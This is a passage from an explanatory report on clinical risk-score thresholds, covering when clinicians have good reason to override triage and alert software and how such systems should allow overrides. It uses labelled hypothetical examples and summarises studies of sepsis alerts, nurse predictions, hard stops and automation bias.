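The randomized trials above compare having a system with not having one. To find a better threshold, a hospital could randomize only the patients near the present one. For example, an emergency department that sends a doctor to everyone who scores 65 or more might choose a band from 55 to 74. Patients above the band would always get the visit and those below it never would. For patients inside it, the software would decide at random. With invented figures, the results might be:

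| Score on arrival | Deteriorated without an alert | Deteriorated with an alert | Alerts per deterioration avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 8% | 7% | 100 |
| 60–64 | 12% | 9% | 33 |
| 65–69 | 20% | 14% | 17 |
| 70–74 | 30% | 25% | 20 |

If the department thinks preventing one deterioration is worth answering up to 40 alerts, it should lower the threshold to 60. A regression discontinuity at 65 would have provided evidence for lowering the threshold, but would not have shown how far to lower it. In this example, the benefit per alert is greatest in the 65–69 group, because staff notice some of the sickest patients without an alert.

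The ethical case for randomizing is strongest near the threshold, where the hospital has the least reason to think either choice is better. It resembles Manski's argument for splitting a group of identical patients, with the added advantage that the hospital finds out which choice was right. A hospital that doesn't want to withhold any existing alerts could randomize only the patients scoring from 55 to 64, although the extra visits would take up staff time. This would show whether to lower the threshold, but not whether to raise it.

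The method is harder to use on a ward, where the software may recalculate a score every 15 minutes. If it made a new random choice each time, almost everyone who stayed in the band would eventually get an alert. Instead, the software could randomly assign each patient a threshold, such as 60 or 70, on admission and keep it for the whole stay.

Small hospitals would also struggle to get a clear answer. A study would need about 3,300 patients who scored between 60 and 64 to reliably detect the difference between 12% and 9% in the table. Hospitals using the same software could pool their results, as long as a score meant roughly the same thing at each.

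### Rescued patients who count as false alarms

Besides making a score seem to overestimate risk, an effective response can make correct alerts look like false alarms. Patients rescued because of an alert look the same in the data as patients who were never in danger. In the invented hospital, the software flagged 135 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom were going to deteriorate. If staff ignore the alerts, all 40 deteriorate and the positive predictive value is 30%. If staff respond and prevent half of these deteriorations, the records show 20 correct alerts and 115 apparent false alarms, so the positive predictive value falls to 15%. Sensitivity also appears to fall, from 80% to 67%, because only 30 patients now deteriorate and the software flagged 20 of them.

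A manager who compared two such hospitals by their false alarms would keep the alert that staff ignored and switch off the one that worked. If the second hospital raised its threshold instead, the remaining alerts would be for sicker patients and would probably have a better positive predictive value. That could make the manager's judgment look right, even though patients who no longer triggered an alert would start to deteriorate again.

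The bias can also make a score look more accurate than it is, if the response to an alert counts as the outcome. The Epic Deterioration Index predicts a combination of events that includes rapid response calls. If an alert automatically brings the team to a patient who is well, and the hospital records the visit as a rapid response call, the alert looks correct. The score could then appear very accurate mostly because its alerts caused the calls it was meant to predict.

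Running the software before launch with its scores hidden from clinicians shows how well it predicts deterioration when no one is acting on the scores. This measure goes out of date as patients and treatments change, but a hospital can keep it current by continuing to withhold a small random share of alerts near the threshold. If 30% of patients whose alerts are withheld deteriorate, compared with 15% of similar patients whose alerts are shown, the alerts are identifying the right people and the response is helping them. If the rate is 15% in both groups, most of the alerts are false and the response isn't preventing deterioration. Withholding alerts for patients with very high scores would be hard to defend, so for them the hospital would have to keep relying on the figures from before launch.

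## When a clinician has reason to override, and how software should allow it

A study can show that acting at a threshold helps patients on average, but a clinician has to decide about one patient and may have information about that patient that the software lacks. That information justifies an override if and only if the score did not use it and it moves the patient's risk across the threshold.

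### How strong the new information must be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how far a new finding should move the risk. It works in odds, meaning the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. In the ovarian cancer example, the threshold is 6%, or odds of 6/94. A patient who scores 4% has odds of 4/96, so the finding must multiply the odds by about 1.5 to reach the threshold. If the patient scores 1%, it must multiply them by about 6.3.

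| Score | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 6% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.7 or more |
| 1% | 6.3 or more |
| 2% | 3.1 or more |
| 4% | 1.5 or more |
| 10% | 0.57 or less |
| 20% | 0.26 or less |
| 40% | 0.10 or less |

The last three rows cover overrides in the other direction, where the clinician wants to leave a flagged patient alone. A reassuring finding has a likelihood ratio below 1. The finding would have to be ten times as common in patients without the condition as in patients with it to justify ignoring a score of 40%.

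Clinicians seldom know a likelihood ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. A nurse's sense that someone looks unwell might easily have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which can justify moving a patient from just below the threshold to above it, but it is much less likely to have a ratio of 12.7.

Overrides close to the threshold are easy to justify, but each one achieves little, because the expected gain from acting is proportional to how far the patient's true risk exceeds the threshold. With a 6% threshold, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 4% risk to 7.7%, which is 1.7 percentage points above the threshold. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a 1% risk to 16.8%, which is 10.8 points above it, so acting on that finding gains about six times as much. The most valuable overrides are therefore for patients whom the software scores far below the threshold,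 and those overrides need the strongest evidence.

### Counting a finding twice

The calculation is wrong if the model has already used the finding. Suppose a patient's fast pulse doubled the odds and raised the score to 4%. A doctor who notices the pulse and doubles the odds again gets 7.7% and overrides, although the risk is still 4%.

The same error can occur with a finding that isn't among the model's inputs. Breathlessness might be three times as common in patients who deteriorate as in those who don't. But most breathless patients also have a high respiration rate, which the score includes. Among patients with the same respiration rate, breathlessness might be only 1.2 times as common in those who deteriorate. A score of 4% should then rise to 4.8%, not 11%, because the ratio to use is always the one among patients with the same score.

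To avoid this, the clinician has to know what went into the score. That is easy with NEWS2, since every input is on the chart. If a machine-learning tool shows only the top few reasons for its score, the clinician can't tell what else went into it, so the screen should also list the inputs the tool used and any that were missing.

### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in the 1950s. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

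An excellent formula for predicting cinema visits could still leave out broken legs. They are so rare that the dataset may not contain one, and a statistical model can't estimate the effect of something absent from its data. More data helps with common omissions, but some facts will always be too rare to include. This is a reason to let clinicians override even a very accurate score.

Meehl generally trusted formulas over clinicians, and his broken-leg example sets a demanding standard for an override. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and that fact almost settles the question by itself. To bring a 90% prediction below 50%, a finding needs a likelihood ratio under 1/9. A broken leg easily meets that requirement, but a feeling that the professor seems tired does not. Only studies of clinicians' real overrides can show how often they rest on anything so decisive.

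### A man with a cut head who takes warfarin

INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a 69-year-old man with a small cut on his head from a collapsed ceiling. He is a little dizzy but conscious, and he walks around checking on other people. He looks low-risk, but he takes warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, so he may be bleeding inside his skull and needs a scan at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head-injury score doesn't account for medicines and puts the risk of a bleed at 4% for a patient who takes warfarin, and that a scan is worthwhile above 6%. If warfarin is 2.5 times as common among similar patients who have a bleed as among those who don't, this patient's risk is about 9%, and the nurse should override the score.

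Warfarin also makes a missed bleed more dangerous, because the bleeding is less likely to stop by itself. If finding a bleed early does twice as much good for him as for other patients, the right threshold for him is about 3%. If he had scored 2%, his true risk would have been 4.9%, which is below the usual threshold but above his own, so he should still have been scanned.

The article favors including the patient's warfarin use in the score. It describes a prototype in which a language model reads the patient's whole record and recommends an urgency level. If that software has already counted the warfarin, the nurse can no longer cite it as a reason to override, because that would count it twice. It would still justify overriding a tool that doesn't take it into account.

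A clinician has reason to override when the software's input data is wrong, as when a patient's record is out of date. If it still lists warfarin for a man who finished taking it two years ago, the software will overestimate his risk. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* gives a real example of wrong data. A patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that they had ordered it at the last visit and that there had probably been a misunderstanding. Any score that used the list would have been wrong until the patient noticed the error.

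When the input is wrong, the clinician should correct it and let the software recalculate, because an override would fix one decision but leave the error in place for the next. The doctors in that study often seem to have reasoned similarly. They overrode more than half of the alerts about uncontrolled blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and one of the most common reasons was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to a single high reading.

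A clinician has reason to rely less on a score when the patient is unlike those it was tested on. If researchers tested the head-injury score only on people who don't take blood thinners, nobody knows how accurate its 4% estimate is for this man, who takes warfarin. That alone isn't a reason to act differently, because a patient can be unusual without being at higher risk. But warfarin makes bleeding more likely, so here the clinician knows to adjust the estimate upward. When it isn't clear whether the risk is higher or lower than the score suggests, another test or a more senior opinion may be the better response.

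This reason for overriding can mislead clinicians treating cancer patients. Doctors tend to give these patients the strongest antibiotics because their weakened immunity makes any infection more dangerous. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36,861 such patients from four randomized trials. In the intervention hospitals, software recommended a standard antibiotic whenever the estimated risk of a drug-resistant infection was below 10%. Use of the stronger drugs fell by 17% to 27%, with no sign that more patients needed intensive care or that hospital stays were longer.

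For most of these patients, having cancer was not a sufficient reason to reject the recommendation. However, doctors could override it for any reason, and they may have done so for the patients who worried them most. The result supports a recommendation that doctors can freely override, but it doesn't show that every cancer patient with a low score could safely have had the standard drug. Only about 1,600 of the patients had a severe shortage of white blood cells, and doctors have most reason to worry about this group.

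A clinician may have reason to override even without new information about risk, because patients weigh the harms differently. Suppose the man knows his risk is 9% but has decided to refuse brain surgery whatever the scan finds. A scan would still help doctors decide whether to reverse the warfarin, but it would help him less than it would help most people, so the right threshold for him is higher. If it is above 9%, not scanning him is correct. Another patient with a 4% risk and no warfarin might fear a missed bleed so much that their own threshold is 3%, which would justify a scan.

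However, a patient's values can justify doing less more easily than doing more, at least while others are waiting. The man who declines a scan frees the scanner for someone else, while the patient who wants one at 4% may delay another patient's care and is entitled to weigh only part of the resulting harm.

A clinician who thinks 6% is too high for everyone has an argument for changing the threshold, but not a reason to override it for a particular patient. If each clinician acted on that view separately, similar patients would get different care depending on who was on duty.

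### When an override takes treatment from someone else

All of these reasons concern one patient. In rationing, an override also displaces another patient, whom the clinician has usually never seen.

Suppose patient A has a 55% chance of surviving with a ventilator and patient B has a 60% chance, so the protocol gives it to B. A's doctor knows something the score left out that raises A's chance to 65%. Taken alone, this meets the Bayesian condition, and an override seems to save more lives. But B's doctor may know something similar that raises B's chance to 70%. In that case, if only A's doctor can override, the ventilator goes to the patient less likely to survive with it. Over 100 such pairs, about five more people would die, even if everything A's doctor reported was true.

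Doctors also look harder for favourable facts about their own patients, as their job requires. If they could all act on what they found, the ventilators would go to the patients with the most persistent doctors.

Someone who hears about both patients should therefore make the decision, such as a triage officer or a panel like the UK's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants. The bedside clinician should be able to correct an input immediately and report a fact the score left out, but not change the patient's priority. The officer needs the authority to use that fact, which New York's ventilator protocol did not clearly give. Before deciding, the officer should also ask the other patient's doctor whether the score left anything out. Ventilator decisions can't wait days for a panel, so they need an officer on call.

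Urgency levels fall in between. Moving one patient up makes others wait longer, but staff can usually reassess those patients, so a nurse can reasonably make the change on their own.

### Advice and written reasons

Software that only advises a clinician does nothing to prevent an override, whether justified or careless. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attribute the modest results of earlier drug-interaction warnings to prescribers rarely responding to them.

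Most soft stops offer a menu of reasons because choosing from one is quick, but the recorded reasons can mean very little. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 6,551 overrides at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. The doctor chose "Will Monitor as Recommended" in 33% of them and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" in 27.1%, so in about 60% of these overrides the doctor claimed to be following the advice. Those doctors may have followed it, in which case the alert should have offered monitoring and dose adjustment as ordinary options, or they may have picked an acceptable reason just to get past the alert.

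A more useful menu would list the good reasons for overriding and attach an action to each. Selecting "The data are wrong" would open the field for correction and recalculate the score. Selecting "I know something the score doesn't use" would open a field for the fact and show the score's inputs, so that the clinician could check whether the score already included it. Selecting "This patient has different priorities" would record what the patient said. The people who maintain the threshold could then see which facts the score most often lacked.

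Requiring clinicians to type a reason can change their decisions. In a trial at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, some clinicians had to write a justification in the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics rarely help. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that such prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the requirement accounts for about 7 of the 18 percentage points.

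That trial excluded patients with other illnesses or infections that might have justified an antibiotic. It therefore showed that requiring a typed reason deters bad decisions, but not how many good ones the requirement would deter. Some overrides in triage are right, so knowing how many good decisions it deters is as important as knowing how many bad ones it does.

### A 10% threshold that doctors could override

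The best recent evidence on overridable thresholds comes from the first of the four antibiotic trials, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024), which randomized 59 American hospitals. If a doctor in an intervention hospital ordered a stronger antibiotic for a pneumonia patient whose risk of a resistant infection was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard one. The doctor could switch with one click or override the prompt. An expert panel had recommended the 10% threshold, which implies that treating a resistant infection with a drug that doesn't cover it is nine times as bad as giving the stronger drug unnecessarily.

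Days of treatment with stronger antibiotics fell by 28.4% relative to the control hospitals. Transfers to intensive care were about equally common with the prompts (6.7%) and without them (6.9%). A threshold can therefore change practice a lot without a hard stop. UCI Health's *INSPIRE*, a page from the research team, gives reductions of 17% to 35% across all four trials.

The prompt's contribution to this reduction is less clear, because the intervention hospitals also gave doctors education and reports on their prescribing. Much of the reduction came from doctors initially choosing a stronger drug less often, for 26.1% of patients compared with 35.5% in the control hospitals, and the prompt appeared only after they had made that choice. They may have learned from earlier prompts, or from the education and reports. The model also classed more than 96% of patients as low-risk, so doctors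 may mainly have learned that resistant infections are rare in general.

### The near-hard stop for warfarin

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses "hard stop" both for barriers that nobody can pass and for those that a third party can lift. Requiring a second signature is a hard stop of the latter kind. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of an order that can go ahead only after a call to a pharmacist or a specialist.

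In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert slightly weaker than a hard stop at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Taking warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. When a doctor tried to prescribe both, the software blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

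The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the stop or to the hospitals' existing procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. With the stop, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. An order counted as dropped if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so the trial would not have counted later reorders.

After about six months the university's review board ended the trial because four patients in the stop group had not promptly received a drug they needed, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two. None came to harm. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better than the pharmacist procedure that using the procedure as a control would be unethical.

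The stop group had 194 alerts. If its clinicians had responded like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not establish. The board could see the four delays, but nobody could identify a patient who had avoided a bleed. The board may still have been right to end the trial, since a long delay in treating a clot or a serious infection can be fatal and the next patient might have fared worse.

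About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs. Although the interaction is dangerous, some of these orders were justified, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. That changes fewer orders, but the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs both drugs and allow the order if there is a good reason.

Powers and colleagues found that hard stops can work well, but that studies of them also reported workarounds, additional alerts and delayed care. The false date of birth in Sarah Murnaghan's transplant record was such a workaround, although staff entered it to comply with a court order. A workaround can be worse than an override because it leaves a false input in the record and no sign that anyone made an exception.

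*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent review of 69 studies of prescribing alerts, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Benefits were less common in the randomized trials (8 of 13, or 62%) than in the studies with weaker designs (50 of 56, or 89%). None of the randomized trials tested an alert that the clinician could ignore without responding, so they can't show how much requiring a response adds. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients.

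In triage, a hard stop that the clinician cannot override makes sense only where justified exceptions are very rare or where someone else can grant one in time. Requiring a second signature is a good compromise if the second person is available at night and is told the fact behind the request. Someone who sees only the score will probably either refuse or sign automatically. When minutes matter, the software could let the clinician act at once and ask a colleague to review the decision afterwards.

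### Free to raise, harder to lower

Software can also make it easier to raise a patient's urgency than to lower it, for example by letting a nurse raise it with one click but requiring a written reason to lower it. NEWS2 has a strict version of this, since a nurse can always call for help when the score is low but can't ignore a high score.

This guards against under-triage, usually the more dangerous mistake, by making the nurse stop and think before lowering a level.

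Requiring nurses to write a reason before lowering a patient's triage level makes the higher level more crowded. Suppose software recommends level 2 for 40 patients a day, and nurses would lower 15 of them if it took one click but only 10 if they had to write a reason. Five more patients a day would then stay in level 2, and the patients behind them would wait longer. With a 6% threshold, requiring a reason is worthwhile only if more than 6% of those extra patients need level 2, or more than 11% if the threshold accounts for harm to the people waiting.

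Making it harder to lower a patient's level may also count the harm of a missed case twice, because the threshold already allows for that harm. It adds caution without anyone having decided to give missed cases more weight relative to unnecessary escalations. The extra caution needs a separate justification, such as evidence that nurses are wrong more often when they lower a level than when they raise one.

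Requiring nurses to give a reason whenever they lower an urgency level could create a lot of work. The prototype that INFORMS describes assigned the correct level to 56 of 100 textbook cases, too low a level to 2, and too high a level to the other 42. A nurse correcting all of this over-triage would have to write 42 reasons for every 100 patients. At 30 seconds each, that is 21 minutes of typing, and a busy nurse would probably leave many patients at the level the software assigned. The requirement suits a tool that rarely over-triages, but over-triage was by far the more common error in Kaiser Permanente's emergency departments.

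*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) tries to test such designs with a program that simulates psychologists accepting an AI's estimate of a patient's depression, raising it, lowering it or deferring the decision. Adding a confirmation step increased acceptance by 23%. But the simulated psychologists follow rules that the researchers wrote, and one of these rules turns weakly held overrides into acceptances, so the result is weak evidence about real clinicians. The paper's practice of recording upward and downward overrides separately is worth copying, because a single override rate doesn't show whether staff are mostly correcting under-triage or over-triage.

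A department could compare the two designs by requiring a written reason for lowering a patient's triage level only on randomly chosen days, then measuring missed emergencies and waiting times. A milder option is to ask for a reason only when the nurse lowers a patient by two levels or the score is far above the threshold, since those overrides need the strongest evidence.

In rationing, by contrast, software should make it harder to raise a patient's priority than to lower it. Clinicians should need an independent officer's agreement to move their own patient up, but they should be able to report with one click that a patient has improved and no longer needs the ventilator.

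## What happens when clinicians override

An override is justified when the clinician has strong enough information from outside the score, but older research casts doubt on how often this is true of real overrides. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' forecasts about people's health or behaviour with those of a statistical rule. The rule was clearly better in 63 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were close to ties. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

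Most of that research compares a person's forecasts with a formula's across all cases. A clinician using triage software sees its score and overrides it only sometimes. A clinician who forecasts worse than the software overall could still be right in the few cases where they disagree with it, so the useful evidence comes from those cases.

### Departures from predicted risk and from guidelines

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), trained a model to predict which emergency patients had a blocked heart artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and those tests seldom found a blockage. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died.

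The doctors might have known something reassuring about those untested patients. To check, the researchers compared patients who arrived on different shifts, since some shifts test more than others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients did better if they arrived on a shift that tested a lot, which suggests that leaving them untested was a mistake. Doctors seemed to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A threshold might have corrected these errors, but the doctors never saw the model's predictions, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

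In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), Abaluck and colleagues studied doctors who departed from a published threshold. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can take a blood thinner that prevents strokes but causes bleeding, and guidelines recommend it above a certain stroke risk score. The researchers used randomized trials to estimate which patients benefit most, then checked whether doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration departed from the guidelines for the right patients. They found that measurable differences in benefit did not justify the departures, and estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

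Neither study's data include everything a doctor sees. A patient who falls every week or never takes their pills may have a good reason, missing from the data, to go without a blood thinner. But such reasons would have to be very common to account for a loss of that size.

### Nurses' forecasts at Mount Sinai

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked whether nurses' predictions add anything to a model's. For two months in 2024, triage nurses at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York recorded whether they expected each adult patient to be admitted. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions, from 574 nurses, with those of a model trained on earlier visits.

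| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model's accuracy was 86.7%. Adding the nurse's forecast as a vote gave 86.2%, so it didn't help.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Judging from the nurses' figures, about one patient in five was admitted, so a rule that always predicted no admission would have been right about 80% of the time. The voting rule was also crude, because it predicted admission only if more than half of the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, the nurse could cancel an admission the model predicted but could not add one.

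More importantly, the model already used the nurses' judgement. Its inputs included the triage notes and the urgency level on the Emergency Severity Index, which the nurse assigns and which was among the three strongest single predictors. Adding the nurse's forecast therefore partly counted the same opinion twice. The study shows that a yes-or-no forecast adds little once a model has the nurse's notes and urgency level, but not that the software could do without the nurse.

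It also wasn't a study of overrides. The nurses predicted patients' outcomes rather than deciding how soon someone should see each patient, and nobody acted on their predictions.

### Disagreements at a Toronto hospital

A smaller study had a different result. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) asked doctors and nurses at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The study collected 3,374 predictions about 960 hospital stays and compared them with those of a model that used demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The clinicians did not see the model's predictions.

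| Who considered the patient high-risk | Share who died or entered intensive care |
|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 60.0% |
| Model only | 34.8% |
| Clinician only | 26.5% |
| Neither | 3.7% |

Among patients the model rated low-risk, those who worried the clinician were about seven times as likely to deteriorate as those who didn't. The clinicians evidently knew things that the model didn't capture, so letting them raise the alarm despite a low score would have been valuable.

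The case for dismissing an alert because the clinician is not concerned is weaker. Among patients the model had flagged, a clinician's lack of concern was associated with a lower risk, 34.8% rather than 60.0%. But hospital staff had said they would accept two false alarms for every true one, and alerts for these lower-risk patients would still have met that standard.

Flagging every patient whom either the clinician or the model rated high-risk caught 49% of deteriorations, 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. A third of the flagged patients deteriorated, so catching the extra cases didn't cause too many false alarms. Some of the gain may come from flagging more patients, since the model could also have caught more at a lower threshold. The results are also based on only 61 deaths or intensive care admissions.

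The results from Toronto and New York are compatible. The Toronto model's inputs did not include the clinicians' assessments, so those assessments could add new information. Combining them with the model's output could also add patients to the list.

### Nurses who depart from TriageGO

Evidence on real overrides in triage comes from TriageGO. Nurses at Johns Hopkins overrode 15% of its recommendations in 2017, but that rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

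R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues later divided nurses at three emergency departments by how often they agreed with the software. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which quotes their paper, nurses with high agreement generally did better than the software would have done alone, while nurses with low agreement always did worse. A nurse who agrees assigns the same level as the software, so if the comparison covered the same patients, any difference in performance came from the overrides. Overrides by high-agreement nurses therefore seem to have generally improved on the software's decisions, while overrides by low-agreement nurses seem to have made them worse.

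These results don't show that every nurse should agree with the software more often. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been better clinicians, who could tell when the software was wrong. If so, pressing them to agree more would remove the overrides that did the most good. The study also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department.

Hospitals may also limit how far nurses can depart from the recommendation. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* quotes a statement that most hospitals using the tool let staff move at most one level up or down from its recommendation. A nurse who thinks a recommended level 4 should be a level 2 could then only change it to level 3. This limit prevents some bad overrides, but it also blocks those that could help most, for patients whose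 urgency the software has badly underestimated. The records would also show the nurse disagreeing by one level instead of two.

### Confirmed alerts in the TREWS sepsis system

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a clinician opens a page in the record and either confirms that the patient probably has sepsis or dismisses the alert.

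*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest, about 17,400. Not every alert is meant to be right, so this override rate isn't necessarily alarming, and older alerts seem to have done worse. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by criteria similar to those of TREWS's predecessor had sepsis.

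The best-known result comes from Adams and colleagues (2022), who compared flagged patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with the other flagged patients who had sepsis. After adjustment for differences between the groups, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that the relative difference was 18.2% and that patients got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

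Reviewers often describe this as an effect of responding. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted within three hours, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly classes it as a cohort study. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to confirm or not, so the two patient groups may have differed from the start.

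A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis. Half have a typical case, with a fever and an obvious infection, and 12% of them die. The other half have a confusing case, perhaps with heart failure as well, and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the typical cases and 30% of the confusing ones, and confirmation does not affect survival.

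| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 350 | 150 | 72 | 14.4% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 150 | 350 | 88 | 17.6% |

In the example, mortality is 3.2 points lower in the confirmed group, a relative difference of 18%, even though confirming saved nobody. The TREWS study found almost exactly the same difference. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but it is hard to quantify how puzzling a patient looks at the bedside.

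The timing of confirmations could also bias the results. If a patient collapses and dies within the first hour, staff may be too busy treating the patient to open the page and confirm the alert. The death is then counted among the unconfirmed alerts, which makes confirming look more beneficial than it is. Clinicians who confirm quickly may also have suspected sepsis already, in which case they would have ordered antibiotics without the alert. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the study understates the benefit.

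Prompt antibiotics help many patients with sepsis, so confirming alerts probably saved some lives. But the 3.3-point difference doesn't measure how many, and it provides little evidence about overrides. The group without prompt confirmation included patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, never opened, or confirmed after four hours. The comparison also left out flagged patients who didn't have sepsis, for whom dismissing the alert was the right decision.

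Studies that compare having alerts with not having them don't show which dismissals were good and which were bad. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used a sepsis alert. This is similar to the TREWS figure but covers everyone in the department, however staff responded. In a trial in Thailand that randomized groups of patients, 68% of those with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. This trial is better evidence that an alert speeds up treatment.

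### Following wrong advice

Clinicians can also fail by accepting a recommendation that they should have overridden. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in AI advice make doctors' diagnoses less accurate in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

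The course evidently didn't protect them. But half of the advice these doctors received was wrong, far more than in any system a hospital would keep, and they had no patient in front of them to check the description against. The trial shows that doctors can be misled in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens at a triage desk.

Explanations may not help either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the screen also highlighted the part of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis,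 yet many clinicians followed the prediction. TriageGO's plain-language reasons are easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, but nurses have only seconds to do so.

Automation bias could also remove the benefit that the Toronto study found. Its clinicians gave their opinions without seeing the model's score. If they had seen a low score first, some would have stopped worrying about patients who were deteriorating, and the combined list would have been little better than the model's own. A department could ask the nurse to choose a triage level before the software shows its recommendation. This takes a few more seconds per patient, but it preserves the nurse's independent opinion and records how often nurses change their choice after seeing the recommendation.

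Some clinicians who follow a wrong alert don't believe it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in her record. The nurse in charge of the shift told him to take her to a room immediately, so overriding the software would have meant refusing a colleague's instruction.

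Fear of blame may have the same effect. TechTarget reports that when one American health system introduced a triage tool called KATE AI, it worked with the nurses' union to assure staff that they would not get into trouble for overriding it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses in Shanghai and found that those who felt safe questioning or overriding an AI system had a better opinion of using it. The survey measured attitudes at one time, not overrides, so it can't show whether reassurance leads to better decisions. It does suggest that a hospital can let nurses disagree with the software and still have them accept it.

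### Ignore, rely, consider, negotiate

A record that shows only whether a clinician accepted or overrode a recommendation hides much of what happened. Sivaraman and colleagues observed 24 intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) as they decided on treatment for real past cases of sepsis with help from an AI system. It recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, list the four patterns the study found:

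- ignore, where the clinician decided without using the recommendation;
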